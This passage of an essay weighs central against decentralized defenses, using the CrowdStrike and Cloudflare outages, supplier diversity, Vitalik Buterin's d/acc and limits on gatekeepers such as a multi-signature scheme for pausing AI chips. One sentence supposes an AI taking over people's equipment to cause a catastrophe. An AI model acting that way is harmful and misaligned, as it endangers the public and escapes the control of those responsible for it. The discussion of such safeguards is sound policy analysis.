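The two harms are rarely equal. A crashed computer usually recovers with its files intact, while a thief can keep stolen medical records forever. If a break-in is ten times as bad as a crash, the limit falls to one machine in 10,000 per hour. But a million simultaneous crashes do more harm than a million spread over a year, because organizations can't cover for one another and all need technicians on the same day.

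A shorter wait often gives most of the benefit. Cloudflare's staff declared an incident three minutes after the December change, so testing it on 1% of the network for five minutes would probably have caught the problem. In the example, a five-minute wait causes a twelfth as many extra break-ins as an hour's wait. At the highest attack rate in the table, that is about 8,250 break-ins, fewer than the 9,900 crashes the wait prevents. But a short test would miss a fault that builds up slowly or appears only during busy hours.

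Neither of the changes that caused these outages was urgent. CrowdStrike's settings collected data on possible new techniques, and Cloudflare turned off a tool that had no effect on customers. Both went out instantly because that was how each company released every change of that type. A company could keep an instant route for emergencies but require someone to justify each use.

### The case against relying on one supplier

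Security researchers had warned about this kind of dependence for decades. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. If nearly all computers run the same software, an attack that works on one works on nearly all of them, and the damage can spread faster than anyone can respond. Geer and his colleagues wanted governments and companies to use a greater variety of systems.

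CrowdStrike's failure was an accident, but it spread for the same reason. Afterward, Congressman Bennie Thompson called for more variety among security suppliers. CrowdStrike replied that size also has benefits. In his written testimony, Meyers compared its network to community immunity, because an attack on one customer helps the company protect all the others. CrowdStrike has an interest in arguing for more customers, but a security company with few customers does see fewer attacks.

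Using two suppliers makes a total failure less likely and a partial one more likely. Suppose each supplier independently has a 1% chance of a serious outage each year. With one supplier, an airline has a 1% chance of losing all its computers. If it splits them evenly between two, the chance of losing at least half rises to nearly 2%, but the chance of losing both halves in the same year is only 0.01%. The split helps if the airline can operate on half its computers. If check-in depends on one supplier and flight planning on the other, the split nearly doubles the chance of grounding flights.

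Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) quotes advice to use more than one company for the system that directs visitors to a website, and to watch for hidden dependence on a single supplier. But a backup route that bypasses the filter leaves the site unprotected whenever the owner uses it, and an attacker who finds the route may be able to use it at any time.

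### Vitalik Buterin's case for decentralized defense

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to central control itself as well as to its accidental failures. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power. He says that when defense is difficult, people accept a protector, who may then stay in power permanently. Easy, widely available defenses make that less likely.

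Buterin also argues that central authorities are often a source of danger. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. If officials are wrong about how a disease spreads, everyone who follows their advice may use the wrong protection. He expects governments to exempt their own militaries from AI safety rules, although he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI.

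He illustrates a better defense with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Widespread air filtering reduces transmission before anyone identifies the virus. People carry pocket air testers, and 60% of them put on a mask when the tester finds the virus and stay home when they test positive. Together these measures reduce new infections to below one per case on average, and the outbreak ends within two months.

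This approach works well for defenses like air filters, which owners can install in advance and which don't need to recognize a particular threat. It works less well for software, where each new flaw needs its own fix. Even the pocket testers in Buterin's story receive a software update within a day of the virus being sequenced. Open-source code would let anyone inspect that update, but most people would still rely on whoever wrote it.

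He also wants to make owners more responsible for their own security, partly by holding them legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Liability might persuade a data center to invest in security, but a school with one technician would probably not hear about the law until someone sued.

### Why small owners still need central defenses

The reply to Buterin is that many owners can't protect themselves in time, as schools and libraries found in the PaperCut campaign. AI tools may eventually patch small organizations' systems, but most of these organizations would get them from a few large companies, which would again control the defense.

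For an individual site owner, a central defense is usually worth the outages. A website that went down in both of Cloudflare's late-2025 outages lost about two hours and 35 minutes of service, or 0.03% of a year, while rebuilding a server after the cPanel attacks took days. But each owner considers only their own site, and nobody accounts for the harm to society when so many sites fail together. That gives governments a reason to supervise the largest providers even if every customer is satisfied.

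Comparing outages doesn't address Buterin's concern about deliberate use of power. In August 2017, Cloudflare stopped serving the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, which left it open to attacks that could force it offline. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had made the decision in a bad mood and that nobody should have that power. He could have done the same to any customer. Governments can also use this kind of control. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

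### Limits on central power

Both sides could accept some central defenses if there were limits on who controls them. Buterin himself describes one for an emergency involving advanced AI. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't use it to punish one country or company. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two while people prepared.

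If each body independently has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing to sign in a given week, requiring all three signatures shuts the chips down unnecessarily in about 3% of weeks, or more than once a year. Requiring any two cuts that to 0.03%, but then a body that correctly sees a danger can't stop the chips unless it persuades another to refuse. Requiring all three makes sense only if an unnecessary pause does far less harm than failing to pause when there is a real danger.

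Having several independent gatekeepers also protects customers from unfair treatment, because a customer refused by one company can go to another. But attackers can do the same, for instance by going to a DNA company that doesn't screen. The companies therefore need a common minimum standard for the most dangerous requests, but can differ on everything else.

Published rules make it easier to notice when a gatekeeper exceeds its purpose. A filtering company has to keep its exact patterns secret until a flaw becomes public, but it can still publish who may order a block and on what grounds. Once the flaw is public, it can also list the rules, as Cloudflare does in its changelog. Outside testing, such as Cloudflare's public contest to bypass its PHP rules, can reveal missed attacks but not unfair refusals.

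An appeal has to be fast to be useful. A shop whose payments stop during its busiest week may not survive a month-long review. For filters, the company could let the owner turn off a single rule at their own risk, as CrowdStrike customers can now refuse new settings. This works when the owner bears most of the risk. It doesn't suit DNA screening or bans on dangerous AI users, where the person asking for an exception may be the attacker, so someone independent has to review those cases.

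A sunset date makes an emergency power expire unless someone renews it. Singapore's orders restricting the accounts of suspected scam victims work roughly this way, since they lapse unless the police extend them. Sunset dates suit legal powers better than software filters. If Cloudflare removed its React2Shell rule after a year, many server owners would have patched by then, but attackers could still reach the unpatched servers.
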